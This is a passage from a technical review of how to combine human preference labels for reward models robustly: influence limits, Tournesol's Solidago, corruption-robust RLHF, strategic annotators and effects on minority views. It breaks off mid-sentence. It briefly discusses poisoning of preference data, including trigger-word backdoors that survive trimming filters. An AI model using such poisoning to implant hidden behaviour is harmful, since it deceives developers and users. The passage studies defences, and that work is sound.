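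After stretching, the first group's scores are 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group's are 0, 2/3 and 1. Averaging item by item gives 0, 1/6, 5/6 and 1. The middle gap is four times as wide as the outer ones, when it should be twice as wide. Allouah and colleagues prove that every reasonable method of this type can fail, and in their worst case the final scores have almost no correlation with the true ones. In that case, each voter scores two poor items, which are the same for everyone, and one better item. The better item always lands near the top of that voter's scale, whether it is slightly better or a thousand times better.

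Their own method, Mehestan, compares voters with one another:

1. Stretch each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of voters, find the items that both scored, and compare the gaps between their scores. Each ratio acts as one voter's vote on how far to stretch the other's scale. Combine these votes with the Lipschitz-robustified mean.
3. Choose how far to shift each voter's scores in the same way.
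4. Combine the adjusted scores for each item with the quadratically regularised median.

In the example, both groups place items two and three 2/3 apart, so neither group's scores need further stretching. The first group scores both items 1/3 higher than the second does. If the groups are equally large, step 3 lowers the first group's scores by 1/6 and raises the second's by 1/6. The four items then have scores of −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6, which are correctly spaced.

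Comparing voters also lets a malicious voter try to shrink an opponent's scale until the opponent looks almost indifferent. Steps 2 and 3 therefore use a resilient mean. Each step runs with L/7, so one voter's effects on other people's scales and on the final score add up to no more than L.

Guaranteeing that a unanimous preference is recovered requires many voters. For each item, (8/L) · (widest gap/narrowest gap)² voters are enough, where the gaps are those between true scores. For the four items above, with L = 0.1, that is 80 × 4², or 1,280 voters per item. Halving L doubles this number. Allouah and colleagues suspect that no resilient rule can be guaranteed to recover a preference that only a majority shares.

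They tested Mehestan on artificial data, with 150 voters and 300 items. Each honest voter knew the true scores but reported them on a random scale and for only some items. Half of the voters never scored the best fifth of the items, and the other half never scored the worst fifth. Once voters scored enough items, Mehestan recovered the true scores well, while the plain median and the median of stretched scores did not. With very few scores per voter, it did worse than the median of stretched scores, because many voters had no items in common for step 2 to compare.

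The researchers then added malicious voters, who all submitted the same random scores for all 300 items, while an honest voter scored about 24. Mehestan with L = 0.1 withstood them much better than a version without a limit, where they could distort everyone's scale. Without malicious voters, the limit reduced accuracy only slightly. Because the malicious scores weren't chosen to do the most damage, the experiment doesn't show how well Mehestan would resist a strategic attacker.

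### Solidago, a system in use

The video platform Tournesol has used a rule of this kind since September 2023. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole process, from accounts and comparisons to a public score for each video. Most research on robust aggregation takes the list of participants as given, but anyone can open a Tournesol account, so Solidago must first set a weight for each account.

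An account earns trust if its owner confirms an email address at a domain where one person can't easily get many addresses, such as the World Health Organization's. Users can also vouch for each other. A fully trusted user who vouches for ten accounts gives each of them 0.8/15, or about 0.05, units of trust. Nobody can have more than one unit. In total, one user's vouches can create at most four times that user's own trust.

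Solidago gives even untrusted accounts some voting rights. On each video, the voting rights it grants beyond users' trust can total at most two units plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who compared that video. If twenty fully trusted users have compared it, a thousand fake accounts would share at most four units.

**Personal scores.** Solidago fits Fageot and colleagues' generalised Bradley-Terry model to each user's comparisons. It also estimates how uncertain each score is and gives uncertain scores less influence on the final result.

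An adapted version of Mehestan puts users' scores on a common scale. It first aligns up to 100 of the most active users who have enough trust, then fits everyone else to them. It skips Mehestan's initial stretching step because scores learned from comparisons already have roughly comparable units.

The final rule for combining users' scores resembles the quadratically regularised median with L = 0.1, but it replaces the median with the score that 80% of users would meet or exceed. A video that most people like moderately can then score higher than one that half the users love and the other half hate. A user with voting right w can move the result by at most Lw.

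**Display.** A last formula, 100x/√(1 + x²), squeezes the result x into the range from −100 to 100.

Tournesol recommends only videos with a displayed score of at least 20. Two users with full voting rights can raise x to 0.2 at most, which displays as 19.6, so a recommendation needs at least three people. If no trusted user has compared a video, untrusted accounts share two units of voting rights on it, so no number of them can lift it over the threshold. Hoang and colleagues chose L partly by looking at such cases. With L = 0.2, three contributors could already push a score above 40. With L = 0.05, the researchers feared that only videos with a very large number of contributors would get a noteworthy score.

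Their evaluation used 30 simulated users, some of whom scored everything in reverse. With a small L, the final scores still correlated positively with the true ones when most users were untrustworthy (the paper says "trustworthy" here, evidently by mistake). When most users were trustworthy, a larger L gave more accurate scores. In a second simulation, users mainly compared videos they liked. This reduced accuracy most when the limit on rescaling was very tight.

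By September 2024 the platform had more than 10,000 active users, who had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. On average, each user had made about 19 comparisons and each video appeared in about 11. Several active users welcomed the new algorithm, but Hoang and colleagues had not surveyed users systematically. A full run took 40 minutes, so contributors could not immediately see the effect of a new comparison.

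They also give no guarantee for the process as a whole. The limit Lw holds when the other users' scores and voting rights stay fixed, but one user can change those by vouching for people or influencing the common scale. The system is still in use. Tournesol's *Algorithms for Secure Algorithmic Governance*, the code's public download page, says the platform uses it, and Bonnet-Weill and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that Tournesol relies on Lipschitz resilience in practice.

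### From a list of videos to a reward model

Tournesol scores a fixed list of items, whereas a reward model has to score responses nobody has seen. For security reasons, Solidago lets contributors influence the scores of only the videos they have compared, and Hoang and colleagues list generalising to other videos as an open problem. A developer who wants the same kind of limit on a reward model could combine either scores or weights.

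The developer would combine scores by running every annotator's personal reward model on a new response and taking the quadratically regularised median of the results. One annotator could then move any score by at most L. The proof doesn't depend on how each personal score is produced, so the limit would also hold for neural networks, for which clipping gave no useful bound on the finished model. Running thousands of separate networks would take a lot of computation, but the personal models could share one network and differ only in the last linear layer. The developer would have to train the shared part on other data, since an annotator who could influence it would influence everyone's scores. The regularised median also pulls scores towards zero, but Bradley-Terry scores have no meaningful zero. The developer would have to fix one, for example by giving a standard reply to each prompt a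 score of 0.

Combining weights gives a single model that takes little compute to run, but the choice of median determines how far one annotator can move it. If the developer applies the rule to each of 768 weights separately, one annotator can move every weight by L, and so move the whole vector by up to L√768, which is about 2.8 when L = 0.1. If the developer minimises ‖z‖²/(2L) + Σ ‖z − θ_n‖ instead, one annotator can move the whole vector by at most L, or 0.1, however many weights there are. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues study this regularised geometric median, and allow the regularisation to pull towards any chosen point instead of zero. For a reward model, that point could be the weights of an earlier model that the developer trusts.

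### Methods that ignore who made each comparison

Much of the research on unreliable feedback pools all the comparisons and assumes that some share of them is false. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) let an attacker inspect the dataset and change up to a share ε of the comparisons in any way, including the responses themselves. They train the reward model with a trimmed Bradley-Terry fit. The algorithm fits the weights, keeps the share 1 − ε of comparisons that fit best, refits the weights to them, and repeats until the fit hardly improves.

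If the data cover every direction in feature space well, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by an amount roughly proportional to ε. With weaker coverage, the bound on this shortfall grows with √ε or the fourth root of ε, which is much worse for small ε. The strongest result requires even the least-covered direction to have coverage of at least five times ε on the paper's scale. The attacks that need the fewest labels violate this condition, because they use a secret trigger word or an invented animal that no honest annotator mentions. The false comparisons fit well in those directions, so trimming would keep them. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested a similar filter, and it kept most such comparisons. Mandal and colleagues worked with linear models, and their July 2026 revision still reports only preliminary simulations in a grid world.

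Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every comparison but give each one its own error term δ_i:

P(chosen response preferred) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ_i)

A penalty λ|δ_i| keeps most of these terms at zero. For a given reward model, the best value is δ_i = max(log(1/λ − 1) − r(chosen) + r(rejected), 0), so the method adds almost no computation to training. Substituting this value into the loss shows that the method works like clipping the gradient of each label's loss with respect to r(chosen) − r(rejected). When the model scores the rejected response two points above the chosen one, this gradient normally has magnitude 0.88. With λ = 0.2, its magnitude never exceeds 0.2. The limit applies to each label, so an annotator who provides many labels can still have a large total influence.

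Bukharin and colleagues prove that the method finds the true reward if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A crowdworker who supplies a constant 4% of the data would break that condition. In simulations of three robots, the method beat standard training when labels contained random errors, when judges were shortsighted and gave most weight to the end of a clip, and when judges were irrational. It also improved on DPO for Llama-2 7B in dialogue and summarisation, with and without randomly flipped labels. None of these tests included a single annotator who consistently biased the labels in one direction.

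Random errors are a weak test because they largely cancel out. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that halving the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses required randomly swapping 16% of the labels for one reward model and 33% for another. Wu and colleagues needed only 0.3% for a targeted attack.

Later work has mostly refined the same assumption. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) introduces a loss that treats flipped labels differently depending on the comparison. In *RoDiF* (2026), which trains robot policies, the developer sets an upper limit on the share of false labels, and the method looks for a policy that agrees with at least the remaining share. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the same problem in learning methods that account for risk.

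These methods work even on datasets without annotator identities, but they can't distinguish sixty false labels by one person from sixty independent mistakes. The developer also usually has to guess the share of false labels in advance, which isn't necessary with a limit per annotator.

### What separate fits cost

Fitting a model to each annotator is difficult when each one gives few labels. Suppose an annotator has no strong preference about flattery, and we estimate a single weight on it from m comparisons between responses that differ by one unit. The typical error is about 2/√m. The median annotator in the five-country dataset made 67 comparisons, which gives an error of 0.24, larger than the average size of the honest weights in the eleven-annotator example. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 1,600 comparisons from the same person.

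Combining many annotators averages out much of this noise. If the errors follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more annotators than the mean for the same precision, which a large project could probably afford. The greater problem is that fits to a handful of labels are systematically wrong. Suppose everyone labels one pair, 60% choose the more flattering response, and the developer fits each person separately with a penalty of λ = 0.1. Each fitted weight is either 1.6 or −1.6, because one label isn't enough to estimate how strong a preference is. The median is 1.6, and it would be the same if 51% or 100% had chosen the flattering response. A weight of 1.6 predicts that people choose that response 84% of the time, whereas a pooled fit without a penalty would give a weight of 0.41 and the correct 60%.

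With many weights, the error is in the opposite direction. Sixty-seven comparisons can't determine 768 weights, so in at least 701 directions the penalty alone determines the weight and sets it to zero. The median across annotators will then be too close to zero on any feature that most of them never compared, even if those who did compare it all agree.

Sharing information between annotators reduces both errors. With personal vectors as short as Freedman's, 67 comparisons may be enough for a fit. But if the developer learns the shared features behind those vectors from everybody's pooled comparisons, limiting the personal weights doesn't limit one annotator's influence on the features. Another option is to represent each annotator by a probability distribution that shows how uncertain their fit is. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues prove that one false input can move the standard averages of such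 distributions arbitrarily far, and construct regularised medians that limit how far it can move the result.

Annotators could also provide more information in the same time. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) fits one model to both comparisons and ratings of single items, which are quicker to give. In simulations with a fixed budget, the mixture did better than either kind alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the algorithm chose which of them to compare. The paper's resilience guarantee covers only one rating or comparison at a time, so a developer who fit each annotator's scores this way would still need a resilient rule to combine the scores across annotators.

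## Annotators who misreport to get their way

An annotator who is neither careless nor hostile may still give false labels to pull the model towards their own taste, which economists call strategic behaviour. For example, someone who mildly prefers flattering responses and expects to be outvoted may pick the flattering response every time.

Annotators can misreport with one-bit labels because the Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from its consistency. Of the ten honest annotators in the earlier example, the one who likes flattery most has a weight of 0.4 and would pick the more flattering response about 60% of the time. By always picking it, that person would raise the pooled weight on flattery from 0 to 0.16. An annotator told to choose the better response might not consider this lying.

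*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes another incentive to misreport. When the reward model's inputs don't capture differences between annotators, training on their pooled comparisons ranks responses roughly by Borda count, which gives a response points for each rival it beats. An annotator can then help their favourite response by voting against its strongest rival, even when they prefer that rival to the alternative.

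### Limiting the gain from lying

A rule for combining preferences is strategyproof if no annotator can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the approximate version, lying may bring a small gain. Let u_i(π) be annotator i's utility from a policy π, meaning the average score that their true weights give its responses. The rule is ε-strategyproof if

u_i(policy after an honest report) ≥ u_i(policy after a false report) − ε

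for every annotator, every false report and everything the others might submit. (This ε is unrelated to the privacy budget.) Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, average both sides over the randomness in the annotator's labels. To lie, in their definition, is to answer as if one had different weights.

Unlike an influence limit, strategyproofness restricts only what annotators gain by lying, so an honest annotator may still change the result a great deal. The median is strategyproof for people who want the result close to their own view, but one annotator can still move it a long way, as the earlier split between scores of 0 and 5 showed. Someone whose view is above the median can move it only by reporting a value below it, which pushes the median further from their view.

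The clipped mean limits each annotator's influence, but anyone who wants a higher result gains by exaggerating. For a single score, the quadratically regularised median also limits influence, and annotators gain nothing by exaggerating because making a report more extreme never pulls the result further towards that report.

### Two annotators and two responses

Kleine Buening and colleagues show how an annotator can gain by lying in an example with two annotators, whose true weights on two features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The policy must choose between response a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and response b, with features (3/4, 0). The developer picks the response with the higher total utility.

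| Response | Utility to annotator 1 | Utility to annotator 2 | True total | Total if annotator 1 reports (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If both are honest, the developer picks a. Annotator 1 is indifferent to the second feature but can switch the choice to b by claiming to dislike it. Annotator 1 gains 1/4 from the lie, and annotator 2 loses 1/2.

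Protecting the worst-off annotator doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. MaxMin-RLHF picks the response that maximizes the lowest utility any annotator gets. If annotator 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2) instead, this method also picks a when both annotators are honest and b when annotator 1 tells the same lie.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic annotator can make Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximises a cautious estimate of average utility, perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, the strategic annotator cares only about feature 2. All the other annotators care only about feature 1, and their weights on it add up to 1. Nobody cares about feature 3. Response a has almost one unit of feature 1, while response b has 0.01 units of feature 2 and almost one unit of feature 3. The strategic annotator claims a weight of 1 on feature 3, which makes b win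 narrowly. Total utility falls from almost 1 to 0.01, all of which goes to the strategic annotator.

The lie works only because one annotator can report a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. If the developer clipped every report to the length of the other annotators' weight vectors, the lie would fail with three or more annotators. An influence limit can therefore prevent the worst damage from lying even if it leaves some incentive to lie.

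### The price of complete honesty

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s, limits which voting rules can remove the incentive to misreport altogether. A strategyproof rule that can produce at least three different winners must be a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins. The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order and that the rule involves no chance.

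Kleine Buening and colleagues apply it by turning an election into a reward-learning problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, so linear weights can express any ranking. A strategyproof way of training a policy would then also be a strategyproof voting rule.

A dictatorship can be very bad for the group. Suppose the dictator values response a₁ at 1 and a₂ at almost 1, while each of the other k − 1 annotators values a₂ at 1 and a₁ at almost nothing. The dictator chooses a₁, which gives a total utility of about 1, when a₂ would have given almost k. Every strategyproof method therefore achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. With ten annotators this limit is 10%, and collecting more labels doesn't raise it.

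Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. A later theorem by Allan Gibbard shows that a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery between dictators and rules that choose between two fixed options. Suppose each of k annotators has a different favourite, worth almost nothing to the others, but they all share a second choice they like almost as much as their favourite. The shared choice would give nearly k times the welfare of any favourite, but a dictator never picks it. With enough possible compromises, the two-option rules will rarely pick it either.

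### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

These theorems allow for every possible set of preferences and responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting what the policy can choose between. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. Fit each annotator's weights to that person's comparisons. The result is a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the weights that make the observed labels most probable.
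2. Around each estimate, draw a region that contains the weights behind that annotator's labels with high probability.
3. Pick one weight vector from each region and take the coordinate-wise median. Repeat this for every possible combination to get a set of medians.
4. Judge each policy by its lowest utility under any of these medians, and choose the policy for which this figure is highest.

The method assumes that every annotator's utility is linear in the same known features. It also assumes that the policy can set its average amount of each feature independently, so that the achievable combinations form a box (a hyperrectangle). For example, its responses could become more flattering without becoming longer or less accurate.

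In such a box, the best policy maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Only the signs of the median weights matter, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. An annotator who likes flattery gains nothing by exaggerating how much they like it, and claiming to dislike it can only hurt them.

Without the box, an annotator can gain by lying under a coordinate-wise median. Suppose the policy can only choose between responses a and b from the earlier example, and three annotators have weights (1, 0.4), (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). The median is (0.5, 0.4), which gives a a score of 0.45 and b a score of 0.375, so the policy chooses a. If the first annotator reports (1, 0), the median becomes (0.5, 0) and the policy chooses b, which raises that annotator's utility from 0.7 to 0.75. Real responses often involve this kind of trade-off,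 so the box is a strong assumption.

Even inside the box, the guarantee is only approximate because the developer has to estimate weights from noisy labels. An annotator with a weak preference may have a region that includes both positive and negative weights, and answering more decisively moves it away from zero. With n comparisons from each annotator and d features, the gain from lying is at most of the order

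κ_i √(d/n)

where κ_i measures how poorly annotator i's comparisons cover the features that possible policies might use. The annotator can't change κ_i by lying, since it depends only on the responses they saw. For the median annotator in the five-country dataset, with 67 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.27 with five features and 3.4 with 768. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the bound rules out very little with 768 features.

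The method also loses some welfare, because it optimises a cautious median where the aim is the best average utility. With k annotators, the loss is at most of the order

√(d/k) + κ* · k√(d/n)

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the features of the best policy. The bound also holds if annotators exaggerate their weights but keep the right signs, because this only makes the signs easier to detect. With five features and the five-country dataset's 3,603 annotators, √(d/k) is only 0.04, but k√(d/n) is almost 1,000. The extra factor k is probably an artefact of the proof, since a median can't move further than the largest change in any one of its inputs.

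I doubt that the other term holds as generally as the paper states. Its proof needs the median to approach the mean as the number of annotators grows, which happens when preferences are distributed symmetrically but not in general. If 60% of annotators have a weight of −0.1 on flattery and 40% have a weight of 1, the mean is 0.34 but the median stays at −0.1 however many people take part. The method would then minimise flattery, although maximising it would give higher average utility.

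### One vote for each pair of responses

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also assumes linear utilities, but restricts every prompt to two responses. Each annotator's weights imply a vote for one of them, and a rule turns the votes into a probability of choosing each response. If switching a vote to a response never makes that response less likely, the honest vote is best on every pair of responses. An annotator's utility is a sum over pairs, so the rule is strategyproof.

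Majority voting meets this condition, and so does picking one annotator at random and following their choice. In the two-annotator example, random selection chooses a and b with equal probability. Total utility is 7/8, compared with 1 for always choosing a, but annotator 1 can no longer gain by lying. A developer doesn't have to pick an annotator at random, because in general a single model's random responses can give each annotator exactly or very nearly the same expected utility as random selection would.

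Ordinary pooled training comes close to this lottery if annotators always choose the response they prefer and the model is later used on the same mix of prompts and responses as in training. Such annotators can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer a response, because they already choose it every time. But each annotator's chance of being picked then equals their share of the labels, so an annotator can still gain influence by labelling more. Wojtowicz and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the developer fixes the shares in advance.

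They also prove that the lottery's welfare loss can be arbitrarily large in relative terms, for instance when a small group cares strongly about something that the majority mildly opposes. The loss was limited on four datasets of real preferences, including data from 2,387 people in the five-country dataset, because such extreme conflicts didn't arise.

### The geometric median

El-Mhamdi and colleagues study how much an annotator can gain by misreporting under the geometric median, assuming the annotator wants the combined weights to be as close as possible to their own. They call a rule α-strategyproof if misreporting never reduces the distance between the combined weights and the annotator's true weights by more than a factor of 1 + α.

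In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median, and α is zero when the number of voters is odd. When the number is even, taking the midpoint of the two middle reports creates an incentive to lie. For example, if two voters want 0 and 1, the midpoint is 0.5, but the first voter can move it to 0 by reporting −1. Adding a fictitious voter with a fixed report removes this incentive.

In two or more dimensions, a voter can't pull harder by exaggerating, but can change the direction of their pull. In an example with three voters, one of them very far away, this brings the result up to 1.15 times closer to the strategic voter's true view. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no fixed α bounds the gain in every case. The gains are largest when the other voters disagree mainly about one issue. A strategic voter then reports a view closer to that line of disagreement, giving up some influence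 on other issues to gain more on the main one. If everyone does this, the reports become more polarised and the incentive to misreport grows.

The gain is limited when there are many voters and their views follow a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. Let Λ be the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the total distance to the voters, measured at the geometric median. The limiting α in their theorem then lies between

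(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and Λ − 1

If the curvature is the same in every direction, Λ is 1 and the incentive disappears as more voters join. If Λ is 4, α is between 0.25 and 3. Rescaling the features to weaken pulls along polarised issues can reduce the incentive, but finding the right scaling is an open problem.

### Charging for influence

Payments might make honest reporting the best strategy if voting rules alone can't. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers groups that each submit a reward model to a developer who maximises total welfare. It shows that without payments, groups can usually gain by misreporting.

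The standard solution is a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each participant for the harm their report does to everyone else. In the two-annotator example, annotator 2 would get a utility of 1/2 if annotator 1 weren't there. When annotator 1's lie switches the choice to b, annotator 2 gets 0, so annotator 1 must pay 1/2. Annotator 1 gains only 1/4 from the lie, so lying leaves them worse off. If they are honest, the developer picks a and they pay nothing.

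The scheme requires measuring utility and money on a common scale, which one-bit labels don't allow. It would also charge annotators, who normally expect to be paid, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes that pay for honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. Output agreement pays people whose answers match, and Bayesian truth serum pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Such payments give annotators a reason to make an effort, but an annotator who cares enough about the model's behaviour may accept lower pay to influence it.

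### Giving accurate annotators more weight

A developer can also reward honesty with influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, assume that annotators want as much weight as possible over many rounds. Each one reports a probability q that response A is better than response B, and the developer averages these reports using the current weights. The developer later learns the correct answer y, which is 1 or 0, and updates each annotator's weight:

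new weight = old weight × (1 − α · average of (q − y)²)

Here α is a step size. An annotator who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a squared error of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest when q = p, so honest reporting maximises their expected weight.

Many other scoring rules lack this property. Suppose the developer gives a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the correct answer, 0.5 to reports within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 if they report 0.6, but 0.6 if they report 0.8.

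*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) proves that two common alternatives also give annotators a reason to misreport. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement between annotators reward people for copying the majority. Hedge, which multiplies weights by e^(−η · error), rewards exaggeration, but only slightly when the learning rate η is low. With one prompt per round and η = 0.28, someone who believes the probability is 60% would do best to report about 61.5%.

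Over T rounds with N annotators, the total squared error of the paper's own method exceeds that of the best single annotator by at most 3√(T ln N/2). The bound on the average excess per round therefore shrinks over time, but slowly. With 100 annotators and weekly updates, it would take about 160 years to fall below 0.05. In a simulation with five workers, the method learned much faster, and after 500 rounds the most accurate worker had over 90% of the weight.

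That result conflicts with the aim of limiting any single annotator's influence, because the method is designed to concentrate weight on one person. An annotator could also report honestly for months to gain weight, then use it to push a false claim. The proof of truthfulness doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that annotators want weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators care about the final policy, which seems more realistic for someone trying to steer a model.

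The method also needs a correct answer to score people against. The 2024 version takes it from customers' later experience, while the 2026 version covers questions such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is busy. There is no such answer for whether a response is too flattering.

### Tests on language models

Almost none of this work has involved training a language model on strategic labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested the geometric median on simulated votes in two dimensions. Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's preferences but calculated the results of each rule directly, without training a model or simulating liars.

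Hao and Duan's 2026 paper fine-tuned only GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. The model learned to use reports from sensing devices to predict whether radio channels were busy, over 20 rounds of 20,000 training examples. Their method improved on the original model more than the median, Hedge and three other methods did. The experiment shows that the weighting can work when a correct answer exists, but it provides little evidence about how the weighting would work when people compare chatbot responses.

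Nobody seems to have measured how often paid annotators exaggerate to steer a model. Hao and Duan cite weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain and crowdworkers who lie in screening questions to get better-paid tasks. Both examples show that people misreport when they benefit from it, but neither group was trying to steer a model.

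## What influence limits do to minority views

Influence limits apply to honest annotators as well as dishonest ones, so they also change whose preferences the reward model reflects. A limit can make the result fairer by stopping the busiest annotators from outweighing everyone else, but it can also suppress the views of people who sincerely disagree with the majority.

### One person, one unit of force

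Weighting annotators equally can lower or raise a minority's influence, depending on how many comparisons its members make. Suppose 90 annotators prefer short answers and make 67 comparisons each, while ten prefer long answers and make 640 each. The ten supply 51% of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on the pooled data would favour long answers. Equal weighting would reduce their share of the total weight to 10%. But it can help a minority whose members have little time. If 30 of 100 annotators make 20 comparisons each and the other 70 make 67 each, the 30 supply only 11% of the data, and equal weighting raises their share to 30%.

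El-Mhamdi and colleagues credit the geometric median with this kind of fairness, which they call "one voter, one vote with a unit force".

A reward model can serve some groups better than others even when all annotators have equal influence over its training. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Each rater judged 15 to 18 prompts, so nobody could dominate by volume. A single reward model still agreed with one group's choices 56% of the time, but with the other two groups' choices only 40–41%. Its overall accuracy was 47%, worse than guessing, so a better model might have shown a smaller gap.

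Sometimes no single set of scores can represent everyone. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as a, b, c; as b, c, a; and as c, a, b. Two thirds of people then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. To match these majorities under the Bradley-Terry model, each response would have to outscore the next by log 2, but score differences around the cycle must add up to zero. Limiting individual annotators' influence doesn't remove such cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that richer features can make the problem worse by exposing the reward model to more of them.

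### Sincere dissenters and liars

An aggregation rule uses only the submitted data, so it treats k sincere dissenters exactly as it treats k liars who submit the same labels. A rule that prevents any k liars from changing the result therefore also prevents k dissenters from changing it, unless the developer has other information about the annotators, such as proof of who they are.

For example, suppose 100 annotators score a response that contains a joke about a religion, and the same response without the joke scores 0. Seventy mildly like the joke and give the response 0.2. The other 30 find the joke offensive and give the response −3.

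| Rule | Score when the 30 report −3 | Score when they report −30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.76 | −8.86 |
| Mean after clipping reports to between −1 and 1 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Lipschitz-robustified mean, L = 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Quadratically regularised median, L = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both medians return the majority's score, no matter how strongly the minority objects. A reward model with that score would predict that 55% of people prefer the joke, but the true figure under the Bradley-Terry model is 40%. The robustified mean also limits each annotator's influence to 0.1, yet it gives the joke a score of −0.55. An influence limit can therefore still let a minority of this size affect the score. But if the 30 reports came from one person with 30 accounts, the robustified mean would return the same −0.55, whereas the medians would still return the majority's score.

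AUP-RLHF, the private training method of Zhang, Lei and colleagues, can remove annotators with minority views entirely, because it drops any annotator whose mean gradient isn't close to those of at least half the batch. In a batch of 50, it would drop five annotators who agree with each other but not with the other 45.

Ignoring the noise in the algorithm's test of overall agreement, a sixth dissenter would stop training instead, because the batch would fail that test. Even a minority of 8% would have six or more members in about a fifth of random batches of 50. The developer can include dissenters by raising τ, the maximum distance that counts as near, but this also increases the noise and makes the whole model less accurate.

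Unusual labels are also poor evidence of careless work. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common measures of annotator reliability on two datasets with known spammers. In one, 123 people rated potentially harmful text; in the other, 207 crowdworkers answered a survey about their work. Filters based on these measures worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators. On the survey, they never classified people as spammers or genuine annotators more accurately than a rule that kept everyone. Removing more than about 5% pulled the average answers away from those of the genuine annotators.

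Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from other annotators, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. A filter based on disagreement may therefore keep a spammer who always picks the most common answer and remove an honest dissenter.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) provides more direct evidence that dissenters are attentive. It examined social media posts that annotators had labelled differently, mainly as hateful or offensive, and the words they had highlighted to justify their labels. The highlighted words overlapped by an average of 0.59 for pairs who disagreed about the label, compared with 0.57 for pairs who agreed. Those who disagreed had apparently read the same words but judged them differently. Some training methods nevertheless treat minority labels as harmful. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), on image generators, aims to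 "mitigate the negative impact of minority samples".

### Who pays for clipping and noise

Differential privacy clips gradients and adds noise to them, which can reduce accuracy most for small groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93%. Together they lowered it to 77%, while accuracy on the 2s fell only to 98%.

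The model fits rare examples badly at first, so they produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most, leaving them about as large as the noise. Dissenting annotators face a similar problem when a reward model is trained, because labels that contradict the model produce the largest gradients. Suppose the weight on flattery has reached 2 and two responses differ by one unit of flattery. A clipping threshold of 0.2 then removes more than three quarters of the gradient from an annotator who always picks the less flattering response, but nothing from an annotator who always picks the more flattering one.

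A very low clipping threshold turns an estimate of the mean into an estimate of the median. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, using data in which 60% of the points lie around 0 and 40% around 1, so the mean is 0.4. Their method automatically lowered the threshold as typical gradients shrank. As the estimate approached 0, the majority's gradients became tiny and the threshold fell too. Every minority point then had the same tiny influence on the estimate, however far away it was, and the estimate ended at 0.

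In the joke example, suppose each annotator's gradient is the distance from the current score to their own, clipped to a maximum of C. For values of C up to about 2.2, the score settles at 0.2 − 3C/7, so the minority's objection makes it negative only if C is above 0.47. Zhao and colleagues set a minimum threshold for adaptive clipping. On two image datasets, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing class by more than ten percentage points over adaptive clipping without a minimum.

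Noise matters more in small groups even without clipping. Suppose each of n people in a group answers one yes-or-no question, and a share q of them say yes. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) compares the ordinary sampling error with the privacy noise in the estimated share:

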